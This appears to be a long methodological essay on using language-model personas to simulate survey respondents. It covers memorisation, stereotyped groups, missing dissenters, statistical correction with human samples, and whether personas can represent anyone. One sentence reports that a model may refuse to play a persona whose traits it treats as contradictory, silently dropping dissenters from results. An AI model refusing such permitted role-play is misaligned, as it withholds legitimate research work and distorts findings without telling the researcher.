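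Verasight's results have the same ambiguity, because the newer and lower-profile questions were also less partisan. A researcher could separate the explanations by pairing each published question with a new one on the same subject and of similar difficulty. If personas did well on the old question about road charges and badly on the new one, memory would be the more likely explanation.

Training a model to forget a survey's results can make it give minority answers far too often. *LLM Survey Simulation, Synthetic Panels, and AI Across the Survey Lifecycle* (2026), a digest of survey research, summarises an attempt to remove this knowledge from Llama 3, using a survey of Americans' economic expectations. In the survey, 44% of people's answers were more than three percentage points away from the most common answer. The original model matched the most common answer 92% of the time and appears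 to have given no answers that far away. After two kinds of training designed to remove what the model knew, 97% and 98% of its answers were that far away.

New questions are a better test because the model can't have memorized their results. The researcher writes the questions, runs the personas and stores their answers before the survey results come out. The model shouldn't have internet access during the run, or it might find related polls. Including a few old questions also helps, since the gap between the personas' accuracy on old and new questions shows how much a test using only old ones would overstate it.

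Elections provide a public version of this test, and the American midterms of November 2026 produced two examples. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* compared predictions for 14 Senate races with the results. The typical error in the margin between the two parties (root mean square error, which gives large misses extra weight) was 8.3 points for synthetic polls, not much worse than the 6.4 points for averages of real polls on the same day. An error in the margin is about twice the error in each party's share, so the synthetic polls were typically off by about 4 points on each share.

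Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues (2026), in *Polling Without People*, simulated one week of polling for the House of Representatives. They gave personas life stories and memories of important events, showed some of them news, and led them through several steps before they chose a candidate. These personas favored the Democrats more than personas with only demographics did, which was the direction real polls suggested. But they moved too far, giving the Democrats a lead of 18.7 points when the polling average was 8.7. The personas that saw news leaned further towards the Democrats than those that didn't, although this difference was very uncertain. The news may therefore have added to the error, even though recent information is supposed to help with new questions.

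Recht mentions work by the economist Eva Vivalt in which models were surprisingly accurate at forecasting the outcomes of randomised trials published in 2026. Economists often circulate their findings before publication, so some of these results may not have been entirely new to the models. A model can also predict a trial's result, such as a leaflet raising average support for a charge, without being able to identify which objections remain.

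Elections are an even weaker guide to rare opinions, because almost everyone chooses between two candidates. To test the personas for the car question, the researcher could write ten new questions about local transport, each with at least one option that few people are likely to choose, and put them to 1,000 residents and their personas. If an option had 3% support, about 30 residents would choose it. If no persona chose the rare option on most of the ten questions, the researcher would know not to treat a zero on the car question as evidence that nobody holds that opinion.

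## Detecting stereotyped groups and missing dissenters

A persona set can match a survey's overall result exactly and still leave out most of the people who disagree with their own group. Pew's digital twins exaggerated the differences between demographic groups, which can happen even when the average is right.

Suppose half the city lives in the inner districts and half in the outer ones, and a survey asks whether to lower the speed limit to 30 km/h.

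| | People | Personas |
|---|---|---|
| Support in the inner districts | 55% | 95% |
| Support in the outer districts | 45% | 5% |
| Support overall | 50% | 50% |
| Dissenters in each half of the city | 45% | 5% |
| Variance explained by district | 1% | 81% |

The last row divides the variance as before, into differences between groups and disagreement within them:

Total variance = Σ w_g (m_g − m)² + Σ w_g s_g²

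Here w_g is the share of the population in group g, m_g is the group's average answer, m is the overall average, and s_g² is the variance within the group. The first sum as a fraction of the total is eta-squared (η²), the share that set the ceiling on demographic personas.

If a yes counts as 1 and a no as 0, each human group's average is 0.05 away from the overall average of 0.5, so the variance between groups is 0.05² = 0.0025. The variance within each group is 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.2475. The total is 0.25, and district explains 1% of it. For the personas, the variance between groups is 0.45² = 0.2025 and the variance within each group is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. The total is still 0.25, but district explains 81% of it.

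Comparing the overall answers would not reveal the problem, because both options have the right share and the standard deviation is 0.5 in both columns. Comparing individuals would even favour the stereotyped personas. If the researcher pairs each persona with a random resident of the same district, the stereotyped personas agree with the residents 54.5% of the time (correlation 0.09), while personas with the correct 55% and 45% support would agree only 50.5% of the time (correlation 0.01).

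A minority report based on ten personas from the outer districts would have a 60% chance of including nobody who supports the lower limit, although 45% of real residents there do.

On questions with a longer answer scale, η² can rise because the groups' averages move apart or because answers within each group become more alike. Suppose two groups' averages are 0.2 steps apart and the standard deviation within each is 1. Group membership then explains about 1% of the variance. If the standard deviation falls to 0.2, group membership explains 20%, although the averages are no further apart. A researcher should therefore report the gap between groups and the spread within them as well as η².

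### Personas that follow their group too closely

In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) compared η² for people and models on questions from the General Social Survey and the World Values Survey. They gave two Claude models and two Llama models the demographic details of about 100 respondents per question. Political views explained about 10% of the variation in Americans' answers on whether men should earn the money and women should look after the home, but 60 to 69% of the variation in the models' answers. On confidence in banks, the figures were about 1.5% for people and up to 67% for the models.

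This was hard to see in the overall results. When the models stated a probability for each option, their combined answers to the American questions came close to the human distribution. But in the World Values Survey, people with different levels of education differed by less than 5 points on whether government or individuals should be responsible for people's welfare, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers for those groups differed by 74 points.

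These are extreme cases. The median increase in η² on the American survey was between 0.03 and 0.10, depending on the model and prompt. Only three of the ten American questions had the ordered answers required to calculate η². Small samples also inflate η². With seven political categories and 100 random answers, politics would explain about 6% of the variation by chance. The human figures come from thousands of people, so chance inflates them much less. Chance could therefore account for much of a typical increase, but not for a jump from 10% to 60%.

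The instruction may have contributed too. One of the prompts told the model to "predict how this specific person would answer" and to give a single answer. In the speed-limit example, the best guess is yes for every inner resident and no for every outer one, so even a model with the exact human shares would have an η² of 1 if it followed the instruction perfectly. But Chen and colleagues also found inflated values when they asked for probabilities, so the single-answer format probably isn't the whole cause.

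*Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) measures the gap and the spread separately for ordinary persona prompts. In this table, a value of 1 means the gap or spread is the same as among people. The ranges for Qwen and Gemma cover three American surveys, and the GPT figures come from one of them.

| | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma 4 26B | GPT-6.1-Sol |
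|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between Democrats and Republicans | 1.4–1.8 | 1.6–1.8 | 2.2 |
| Standard deviation within a party | 0.83–0.91 | 0.56–0.63 | 0.41 |
| Variance explained by party | 2.5–3.2 | 3.2–4.3 | 7.6 |

All three models moved the parties apart and made their members more alike. GPT-6.1-Sol did this the most, but it answered all of a persona's questions in one reply, which may have made its answers more consistent. The comparison doesn't show that stronger models are generally worse.

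### The opposite finding

Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, seemingly reached the opposite conclusion a month before Chen and colleagues. They looked for pairs of human groups that disagreed strongly about political issues, moral dilemmas or the appearance of websites. A group could combine up to four attributes, such as age, income, religion and politics. They measured how far apart the matching personas' answers were. The correlation between the human and persona distances ranged from −0.37 to 0.30, and they concluded that personas often give very similar answers even when the human groups they represent differ.

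A correlation can't show that, because it doesn't measure how large the distances are. Suppose three pairs of groups differ by 30, 35 and 40 points among people, and by 90, 85 and 80 points among personas. The correlation is −1, yet every pair is at least twice as far apart among personas as among people. Choosing only pairs that disagree strongly also narrows the range of human distances, which tends to weaken the correlation.

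The result suggests that models are bad at identifying which groups disagree most. Chen and colleagues similarly found that Claude Sonnet 4.6, when asked for single answers, misidentified the group with the most extreme view in half of the American comparisons and 72% of the international ones. A model can exaggerate group differences and also attribute them to the wrong groups.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues also found evidence that personas become alike. In one Qwen model, the average distance between personas' internal representations fell from 14.4 to 5.9 as the researchers added education, decision style and background to age and gender. But two personas with similar representations can still choose different answers.

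Much of the conflict therefore comes from the measures, but the task matters too. Zhao, Guilbeault and Goldberg (2026), in *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models*, showed people and two models abstract art and inkblots. Some prompts asked for a direct interpretation, with the model told, for example, "You are a Republican". Others asked how members of a group would interpret the picture. The same two models then classified each answer by group from its words alone. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The table shows how often GPT-4o mini was right, including on its own answers.

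| Democrats or Republicans? | Direct interpretation | Prediction about the group |
|---|---|---|
| People | 49.3% | 65.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50.5% | 90.4% |

The same model gave almost indistinguishable answers in one task and sharply divided ones when asked for predictions. The prediction task also falsely stated that research had found differences between the groups, so the two tasks differed in more than the wording of the question. Even so, Chen and colleagues' instruction to predict a person's answer was closer to the prediction task.

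Wording can't explain everything, because Bang and colleagues found exaggerated party differences when models were told who they were. Their questions were mostly political, and training data contains a great deal about what Democrats and Republicans think of taxes, but presumably very little about how they see inkblots. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) likewise reports that demographics explained very little of the variation in personas' answers to moral questions.

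Some models also respond weakly to a label. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (Zhao, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on questions where groups' most common answers differed. Given a one-line persona, the models chose the assigned group's most common answer 30.2% of the time and another group's 28.2% of the time. Small model size can't be the full explanation, though, since GPT-4o produced the correlation of −0.37 in the website test.

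Both findings could have the same cause. If a model relies mainly on political identity, it will exaggerate the differences between people with different politics and give almost the same answers for a rural churchgoer and a city student who vote alike. Bhattacharyya and colleagues did find that adding politics or income to other attributes often made personas less accurate, but neither they nor Chen and colleagues tested this explanation.

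### People who disagree with their own side

These distortions remove people such as a liberal who wants higher military spending. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*, Liu, Diab and Fried (2024) call a persona like this incongruous, meaning one of its traits makes another less likely in survey data. Such people are common. In a Pew survey, 44.5% of Americans who identified as liberal or conservative held at least one of the ten beliefs most strongly associated with the other side.

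The researchers gave seven models a persona with one demographic trait and one stance, and asked for statements that this person would agree with but others would not. GPT-4 judged whether each statement supported the assigned stance or its opposite, and its judgments closely matched people's on a sample of 1,200. The table shows how often the models kept to the assigned stance.

| Subject | Stance with no group | Stance common in the group | Stance uncommon in the group |
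|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 91.6% | 92.5% | 75.9% |
| Race | 89.3% | 89.1% | 81.2% |
| Gender | 83.8% | 82.8% | 78.1% |

On average, the models kept to an uncommon stance 9.7 percentage points less often than to a common one. In some cases they generated arguments for the group's usual view even though the prompt specified the opposite view.

The column without a group suggests a simple remedy, which is to leave out the word "liberal" when a report only needs the argument for higher military spending. But a liberal may want higher spending for different reasons than a conservative, and the report would miss those reasons.

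This test was also easier than writing a minority report, because the prompt stated the unusual view. A model given only a plumber's demographic details would have to come up with the idea of charging drivers on its own. GPT-3.5 kept to its assigned stances most reliably, but its statements for each persona were much more alike than any other model's.

The models in that study are now old. In 2026, Pradhan and colleagues tested six recent models, which argued for whichever side they were given. This suggests that current models may follow an unusual stance more faithfully, but the tests didn't include a group label associated with the opposite stance.

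In *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement*, a follow-up on unusual personas, Chu, Pong and colleagues (2026) trained add-ons for three small open models so that a persona's traits would not fade during a conversation. Average accuracy on Pew questions rose from 27–29% with a plain prompt to 38–41%, but that average mixes typical and atypical answers. With the plain prompt, all three models scored exactly 13.8% on politics and 24.5% on journalism, so they may have been giving everyone the same answers. If so, part of the improvement could come from learning which answers are common.

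A more basic problem, described in *The Chameleon's Limit*, is that a model may refuse to play a persona whose traits it treats as contradictory. A researcher who analyses only the completed answers would not notice that these dissenters are missing.

Training a model to represent a group can also remove the group's dissenters. Zhao, Xiao and colleagues trained their models on each group's most common answer, and say they don't claim to reproduce the spread of answers within groups. In the speed-limit example, a model trained perfectly this way would produce 100% support in the inner districts and none in the outer ones.

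Bang and colleagues instead build disagreement into the personas. Each persona receives a random level of interest in politics, a set of value priorities, and instructions such as to be somewhat more conservative on taxes than people who share its general politics. These differences are most common among personas with little interest in politics, as research on real voters suggests they should be. The researchers then adjust the answers to match survey totals for each party.

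The new personas' departures from their party's usual opinions stay fixed, which matters because a persona that supports road charges today and opposes them tomorrow doesn't represent a dissenter. Raising the temperature, asking for mixed views and adding life stories also loosened the link between party and opinion, but mostly by making each persona less consistent. On Qwen, personas built with these methods were only 33 to 59% as consistent as people who answered the same survey again ten days later, while the new personas reached 95%.

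After the researchers made the older kinds of persona about as consistent as people, these personas had an error of 2.24 to 2.54 in reproducing how opinions correlate. The new method's error was 1.68, and two human samples differed by 1.10. The method still can't show who dissents or why, because it assigns the departures at random. It also needs survey totals for the question, which a researcher working on a new local dispute won't have.

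### Groups as outsiders see them

A persona set could have the right number of dissenters and still describe the group badly. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, tested this with 3,200 people and 16 identities based on race, gender, age and disability. Some participants answered questions as themselves, and others answered as they imagined a member of a different group would. The researchers then checked whether personas from four models were more like the first set of answers or the second.

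For questions about what it is like to belong to the group in American society, each identity had 24 comparisons, using six measures and four models. The personas were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations in 23 of the 24 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for nonbinary people. On political questions, the pattern remained for nonbinary people (32 of 48 comparisons) and people with impaired vision (27 of 48), but mostly disappeared for White people (15 of 48).

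The researchers attribute this to how seldom online text identifies its author's group. When a text does name a group, an outsider may well have written it. Asked to discuss immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 mentioned "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border". On the car-free centre, a blind resident might care most about bus fares, and a persona that talks only about blindness would leave that out.

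The personas were also too alike. In 100 answers to a question, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to cover only three of the five positions on a scale. Nonbinary personas often described the same problem, that people ignored their pronouns, while real participants included someone who used both "he" and "they".

The study tested three remedies. Replacing "a Black man" with a name such as Darnell Pierre usually brought the answers closer to those of Black participants, but the benefit was less clear for White people. The study used only Black and White names, so this remedy needs testing on other groups, especially since Lutz and colleagues found that Hispanic and Middle Eastern personas generally had some of the worst results. Raising GPT-4's temperature to 1.4 produced nonsense before the answers became as varied in meaning as people's.

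Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson suggest that researchers who only want a wider range of answers avoid sensitive demographic labels. Personas based on hobbies, personality types or star signs produced at least as much variety as demographic ones. The comparison did not include human answers, and some of the variety came from personas mentioning their own invented details.

All four models date from 2023. Bang and colleagues found that personas can still be too alike within a group, but they didn't test whether newer models still sound like outsiders.

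### A checklist for a persona set

These checks need answers from real members of each group.

1. Compare the spread within each group. The researcher should print the average and standard deviation for people and personas side by side, along with η². Both sides should have the same number of answers in each group, because small samples inflate η².

2. Count the dissenters, meaning everyone who does not give their group's most common answer. The right number is the human one, which is sometimes close to zero. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) reports that on abortion, 40% of the subgroups in a major American election survey had one answer that more than 95% of members gave. Very small groups can also look unanimous by chance. If 20% of a group dissents, five random members will include no dissenter about a third of the time. The researcher should then ask the personas again and count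 only those that still dissent.

3. Check combined identities separately. Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026), in *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, conclude that models do worse on rare groups such as Black Republicans, but their figures are mixed. GPT-3.5's average error was 26.9 points for Black Republicans and 29.5 for all Republicans. However, it appears to have identified the majority's side on only half of the 30 issues for Black Republicans, compared with 80% for all Republicans. Only 121 of the 17,673 respondents were Black Republicans. A survey of 1,000 residents would include about seven people from a group that rare, so the researcher would have to recruit more of them deliberately.

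4. Ask members of the group to read the answers without knowing who wrote them. The researcher mixes persona answers with answers from real members and from outsiders imitating them, after editing them all to a similar length. Readers say which ones they think a member wrote and what gave the others away. They should then read the persona answers as a set and say whose view is missing, since ten believable answers can still all come from the same kind of person.

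## Whether a persona can stand for anyone

Suppose a persona set passes all these checks, so its answers have the right spread and enough dissenters, and members of each group find them believable. The councillor might then write that "residents" or "plumbers" hold a certain view, although the researcher has only questioned a model. This raises statistical, political and epistemic objections, which don't all apply to the same claims.

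### Why adding personas doesn't make a sample

A sample can stand for a population because of how researchers choose its members. Probability sampling gives every person in the population a "known and quantifiable chance of selection", according to *Using nonprobability survey samples can be dangerous gamble* by NORC, an American survey organisation. Pew Research Center's *Q&A* says the centre starts with a list of all US home addresses and selects some at random. If the city draws 200 of its 10,000 adults at random, each has a 1 in 50 chance of selection, so each answer stands for 50 adults. The researcher can also calculate how far chance alone is likely to move the result from the truth.

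Nobody draws a persona from the city in this way. A researcher can copy the traits of randomly chosen residents, but the model still supplies the answers, and any error it tends to make will affect all of them. The typical error of an estimate has two parts:

typical error = √(b² + s²/n)

Here b is the bias (the error that would remain with unlimited personas), s is the standard deviation of individual answers, and n is the number of personas. Adding personas reduces only the second term.

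Suppose 20% of the city's adults think shops should receive compensation if the centre closes, but only 12% of a model's persona answers agree. The typical error is 8.1 percentage points with 500 personas and 8.0 with 5,000. With 5,000, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 11% to 13%, so the extra personas make the wrong figure look more precise but barely reduce the error.

Verasight's 2026 test of digital twins shows the same pattern. The company took personas from census records, added political attitudes estimated from about 15,000 survey respondents, and had GPT-5.4 answer 16 questions as each persona. The average error was 6.8 points with 500 personas and 6.7 with 5,000. Surveying ten times as many randomly sampled people would have cut the error due to chance by about two-thirds.

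Verasight sells surveys of real people, but any biased method would produce a flat result like this, whoever tested it. Some of the bias also came from the estimated attitudes, which missed the real figures by 3.6 points on average before the language model had answered anything.

When Verasight combined answers from GPT and Claude, the error hardly changed, which suggests that the two models share many of their biases. A standard adjustment wouldn't work either, because the errors don't always go in the same direction. Verasight's Democratic and Republican personas were both too close to an even split, with average errors of 13.8 and 11.7 points. Bang and colleagues had found that models moved the parties too far apart, so an adjustment that corrected one set of personas would make the other worse.

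Real polls don't fully meet the standard either. Verasight estimates that only 0.5 to 2% of Americans complete the interview when a pollster calls and texts them. Researchers may know each person's chance of being selected, but not of answering. Recht points out that pollsters correct for this with predictive models, and that they could probably forecast elections from those models alone.

Still, a pollster's model changes how much weight each person's opinion gets, while the model behind a persona writes the opinion itself. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) makes the same distinction in its *Code of Ethics* (2026). The code says that AI-generated responses don't count as research participants, that "poll" and "survey" imply mainly human respondents, and that researchers shouldn't use these words for AI-generated data.

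### Correcting the personas with real people

The best reply to the sampling objection is to keep a human sample and use it to correct the personas. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, set out a general method for doing this with any predictive model. The researcher puts the question to a random sample of 200 residents, then builds a persona for each of them and asks it the same question. The researcher also builds personas for the rest of the city, for example from census records. The corrected estimate is

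personas' share in the whole city + (people's share in the sample − their personas' share in the sample)

Suppose the personas predict 12% support for compensation across the city. They also predict 12% among the 200 people, but 20% of those people actually support it. Because the personas are 8 points too low where the researcher can check them, the method adds 8 points to the citywide estimate, giving 12% + (20% − 12%) = 20%. The researcher can make this correction without knowing why the model is wrong.

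But the 200 people had already given the answer of 20%, and the personas change that estimate only when the sample is unusual. Suppose the personas had predicted 10% among the 200 people and 12% across the city. That would suggest the sample happened to include slightly too few people of the kind who favour compensation, and the corrected estimate would rise to 12% + (20% − 10%) = 22%. The method corrects for chance imbalances in the sample, so it helps only as much as the personas can predict who holds the view.

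With unlimited personas, a sample of n people gives the same precision as n/(1 − r²) people would without personas, where r is the correlation between the personas' answers and people's answers.

| Correlation | Variation explained | What 200 people are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4% | 208 |
| 0.4 | 16% | 238 |
| 0.7 | 49% | 392 |
| 0.9 | 81% | 1,053 |

*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives a rule for how much predictions can reduce a sample: by roughly the share of variation in people's answers that they explain. At the correlation of 0.2 that Peng and colleagues found for digital twins, that share is 4%, so even unlimited personas would save the researcher only eight interviews. To halve the sample, the personas would have to explain half the variation.

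Even 208 may be too optimistic for a city. Peng and colleagues built each twin from hundreds of that person's answers, but this method needs the same kinds of information about people outside the sample as about those in it. For most residents, a researcher would have little more than census data, and personas built from demographics alone usually predict opinions poorly.

The formula also assumes that the researcher gives the predictions the right weight. Suppose the personas answer only yes or no, with 12% saying yes where 20% of people do, and the correlation is 0.2. Applying the full correction would add more random error than it removed, and the estimate from 200 people would be only as precise as one from about 150 people without personas. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by using the data to choose the weight. In this example, the best weight is about 0.25, so the unusual sample would raise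 the estimate from 20% to 20.5% instead of 22%. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) says that poor predictions only fail to improve precision, but without a suitable weight they can reduce it.

Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, tested the method on 37 opinion questions from the General Social Survey and 46 questions from an American health survey. They used more than three million census records for each survey to represent the wider population. The best language-model predictions increased the effective sample size by 2.8% for estimating average opinions and 2.6% for health. Conventional statistical programs trained on earlier surveys did better, with gains of 7.5% and 12.2%. On the opinion questions, the language model's predictions would make a sample of 200 people as informative as one of about 206, and the conventional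 program's would make it as informative as one of about 215.

Language models may be more useful when a question is new and there are no earlier answers to train a conventional program on. When Wei and Zhu had models predict how people rated their own health, GPT-5-mini's predictions correlated at 0.44 with the real answers. A conventional program needed about 1,000 people's answers to do as well. But health depends heavily on age and income, which the model was given, and opinions about a car-free centre may depend on them much less.

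For the rarest views, the personas may add nothing. If no persona says that drivers should pay, both persona figures in the formula are zero, and the estimate is the share of the 200 people who say so. With 3% support, the estimate rests on about six people. The method also can't correct a bad human sample. If people who dislike the council tend to ignore its survey, their views will be missing from the correction too.

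Another reply is to weight the personas until their combined answers match known human ones. In *Prompts to Proxies*, Wang, Khoo and Wang (2025) generated varied personas without trying to match them to real people. They then used survey results on some questions to set each persona's weight, and tested the weighted set on other questions from the same survey. Across 14 Pew surveys, this method improved on ordinary prompting and cost about 80 cents per survey.

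The mean squared error was 0.014, which is a typical miss of about 12 percentage points if it refers to the share choosing each option. That is far too large for estimating a view held by 3% of people. Weighting also can't produce an opinion that no persona expresses. When the question is new, the weights rest on the assumption that people divide on it much as they did on the old ones. Prediction-powered inference avoids this assumption because it uses people's answers to the new question.

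### What a representative owes people

A councillor represents residents in a different sense than a sample of residents does, because they can complain to her, ask her to explain a vote, and remove her at the next election. Accuracy alone doesn't give anyone this role, just as a neighbour who could predict all your votes wouldn't be entitled to cast them for you.

Agnew, Bergman and colleagues (2024), in *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion*, make a similar argument against replacing research participants with language models. They reviewed 16 such proposals, from 13 papers and reports and 3 commercial products. Fourteen of the proposals mentioned greater speed or scale, eight suggested that simulated people could make data more diverse, and six presented simulation as a way to protect people from harmful research.

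Better models might fix some problems that Agnew and colleagues describe, such as false statements and stereotyped minorities, but others would remain because they concern power. In their account, representation means finding out what people need and responding when that changes, and inclusion means giving people some control over the process. A participant can withhold information, drop out or object to the project. When a model replaces the participant, the developers take over these decisions.

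Suppose the councillor reports that self-employed plumbers would accept a charge. The plumber persona never agreed to speak for them and can't object if she misuses its answer. Real plumbers may not know about her report. If a rise in fuel prices turns them against the charge, the persona's answers will still support it until someone gives the model new information.

People are most tempted to use personas in place of groups that are hard to recruit. Writing 20 personas with limited mobility takes a few minutes, while finding 20 such residents and a meeting room they can all reach might take weeks. But Agnew and colleagues argue that simulating a group can continue its exclusion. A report based on these personas would mention wheelchair users, but no wheelchair user would have had a chance to change it.

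Part of this objection also applies to surveys, since the other 9,800 adults didn't appoint the 200 in the sample. Agnew and colleagues also acknowledge that much human participation is shallow. But people in a sample can at least refuse, and their answers change when they change their minds. Courtney Kennedy, who oversees survey methods at Pew, accepts that AI may in time imitate people's answers more accurately. She still considers asking real people central to polling, because polls let leaders hear about people's hardships and what they want done. Making personas perfectly accurate would therefore resolve the sampling objection but not this one.

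### Personas as a first draft

People who use personas only to prepare for a consultation can accept the political objection, because they don't claim that the personas represent anyone. *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026) interviews Claudio Novelli of Yale's Digital Ethics Lab, who helped write guidelines on when political parties can use simulated focus groups. The guidelines advise against using them to learn how voters make sense of politics. For decisions such as testing a message, the guidelines advise parties to consider how serious and reversible the decision is, and how closely the simulation resembles real voters. Novelli accepts using simulated focus groups for internal brainstorming, but not for deciding whether to join an alliance.

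Using a persona to help draft a questionnaire on the car-free centre would be fairly safe. Suppose the first draft lets residents choose only between closing the centre and leaving it open. The plumber persona's answer includes charging drivers, so the researcher adds that option and sends the questionnaire to real residents. They can support the charge, reject it or explain why it wouldn't work, and only their responses are counted.

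Whoever drafts the options still has some power over the result. If none of the personas mentions compensation for shops, residents may never get to vote on it. Agnew and colleagues want participants to help set the agenda, which here would mean inviting a few residents to help write the questionnaire. A blank box for other proposals would also help, although people tend to choose from the options listed.

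Jennifer Stromer-Galley, a professor at Syracuse University whom Karpas also interviewed, worries about what happens when leaders use AI to find out what the public thinks and then repeat its answers to the public. People may come to see these artificial opinions as their neighbours' real ones. Even an internal draft could have this effect if the councillor uses it to describe what residents want before anyone has asked them.

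Agnew and colleagues leave some room for simulated participants if real ones supervise them. For example, five plumbers could read the persona's answer, rewrite it, or tell the researcher to withdraw it. If they approved the final version, the report could say that five plumbers endorsed the answer. Its authority would come from the plumbers, and the persona would only have saved them some writing. Some residents may also be happy to leave the early stages to personas, but Agnew and colleagues say researchers should ask people whether they want to give up their role rather than assume they do.

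### Hearing arguments from people who believe them

In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that people don't really understand their own opinions until they can answer the best case against them. He thought people must hear opposing arguments "from persons who actually believe them", because believers defend them in earnest and do their best for them. He didn't think it was enough to hear these arguments from teachers on one's own side, who present them along with refutations.

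A persona can meet part of this requirement, because recent models can argue forcefully for either side, as Pradhan and colleagues found. But a persona can sound more like the teacher Mill describes than the believer, since models often portray groups the way outsiders do. A strong argument for the charge might also leave out the details that matter most to someone who would pay it.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) tested the difference between real and assigned disagreement in *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent*. In their laboratory experiment, some groups faced an authentic dissenter, who disagreed with the majority and believed it was wrong. Other groups faced a devil's advocate, who had the task of arguing against the majority. The researchers compared three versions of this role:

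- The group didn't know what the advocate really thought.
- The group knew that the advocate really agreed with the majority.
- The group knew that the advocate really held the dissenting view.

People came up with more and better solutions with the authentic dissenter than with any of the three kinds of advocate. The last advocate believed the argument and the group knew it, so the assigned role itself seems to have weakened the effect. Perhaps people felt less need to reconsider their views when they could treat the disagreement as an exercise. Related work by Nemeth and colleagues suggests that a devil's advocate can even lead people to think of more reasons for the view they already hold.

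Every persona is an assigned role, and a clear label such as "written by an AI model as an invented plumber" may make readers take its argument less seriously, as some participants did with the AI devil's advocates that Lee and colleagues tested. Removing the label might make the argument more persuasive, but only by deceiving readers.

The experiment involved conversations between people, and a councillor reading a report may react differently. She can't question the dissenter to find out whether the view is sincere, but she doesn't have to defend herself in front of a group. The study measured how dissent affected people's thinking, not whether the dissenter was right.

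### Judging arguments without a believer

The natural reply is that the quality of an argument doesn't depend on who states it. One persona says that exemptions to a car ban will multiply until the ban has little effect. The councillor can check this against other cities that have closed their centres to cars. If exemptions did multiply there, the warning deserves attention even though the persona has no beliefs.

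Mill partly agreed. He wrote that if an important truth has no opponents, "it is indispensable to imagine them" and give them the strongest arguments a devil's advocate can find. In the city, though, 300 real people want drivers to pay, so Mill would advise finding some of them. A persona would be more useful for a position that nobody has defended yet, or whose supporters are afraid to speak.

Some reasons are also testimony, so their value as evidence depends on who gives them. A councillor can check the timetable if a resident says that the last bus leaves before her shift ends. But if a plumber says that he would rather pay than face a ban, the main evidence is his word, and the same sentence from a persona shows only that a model can write it.

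Agnew and colleagues give the example of an alien that appears in a laboratory and nudges a computer mouse, recording a 2 on a seven-point scale of preference between two websites. A researcher can't count this as a preference, because she has no reason to think that the alien has preferences like ours. If a person chose 2, the researcher could imagine being in that person's place. Agnew and colleagues accept that models are less foreign than the alien, since they learn from human writing, but doubt that a researcher can imagine being in a model's place in the same way.

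The reply therefore works for arguments whose premises readers can check or weigh, but not for claims about what someone has experienced or would accept. A researcher could mark these claims in the minority report and look for a resident who can confirm them. If nobody can, the researcher could change "I would rather pay" to "some people might rather pay", so readers can treat it as a guess.

### Which claims survive

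The councillor could use the persona answers to support three quite different sentences.

| Sentence | Sampling objection | Political objection | Epistemic objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| "12% of residents want compensation for shops." | Defeats it, unless a human sample corrects the figure | Doesn't affect the number | Doesn't affect the number |
| "Plumbers would accept a charge." | Defeats it as a claim about most plumbers | Defeats it as a statement on their behalf | Defeats it as testimony |
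| "The city could charge drivers and spend the money on trams." | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply, if residents can still reject or add options | Makes it less persuasive |

Fixing one fault in the sentence about plumbers doesn't fix the others. A random sample of plumbers could show that 70% would accept a charge, but it wouldn't give the councillor permission to accept one on their behalf. A plumbers' association could speak for its members without a survey, because they can vote out its leaders, but the association could still be wrong about what most of them think.

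A proposal from a persona can still be considered on its own because it implies nothing about who holds it. Calling it a minority opinion implies that at least one person does, so the report should call it a possible position until the researcher finds such a person.

The sampling objection also applies if the councillor says that the list is complete. A large enough random sample of residents will probably include even a rare view. Adding more personas may not help, because the model may never produce that view under any persona. The councillor can publish the list as "Positions to consider", but she would need to ask residents before calling it "What residents think".
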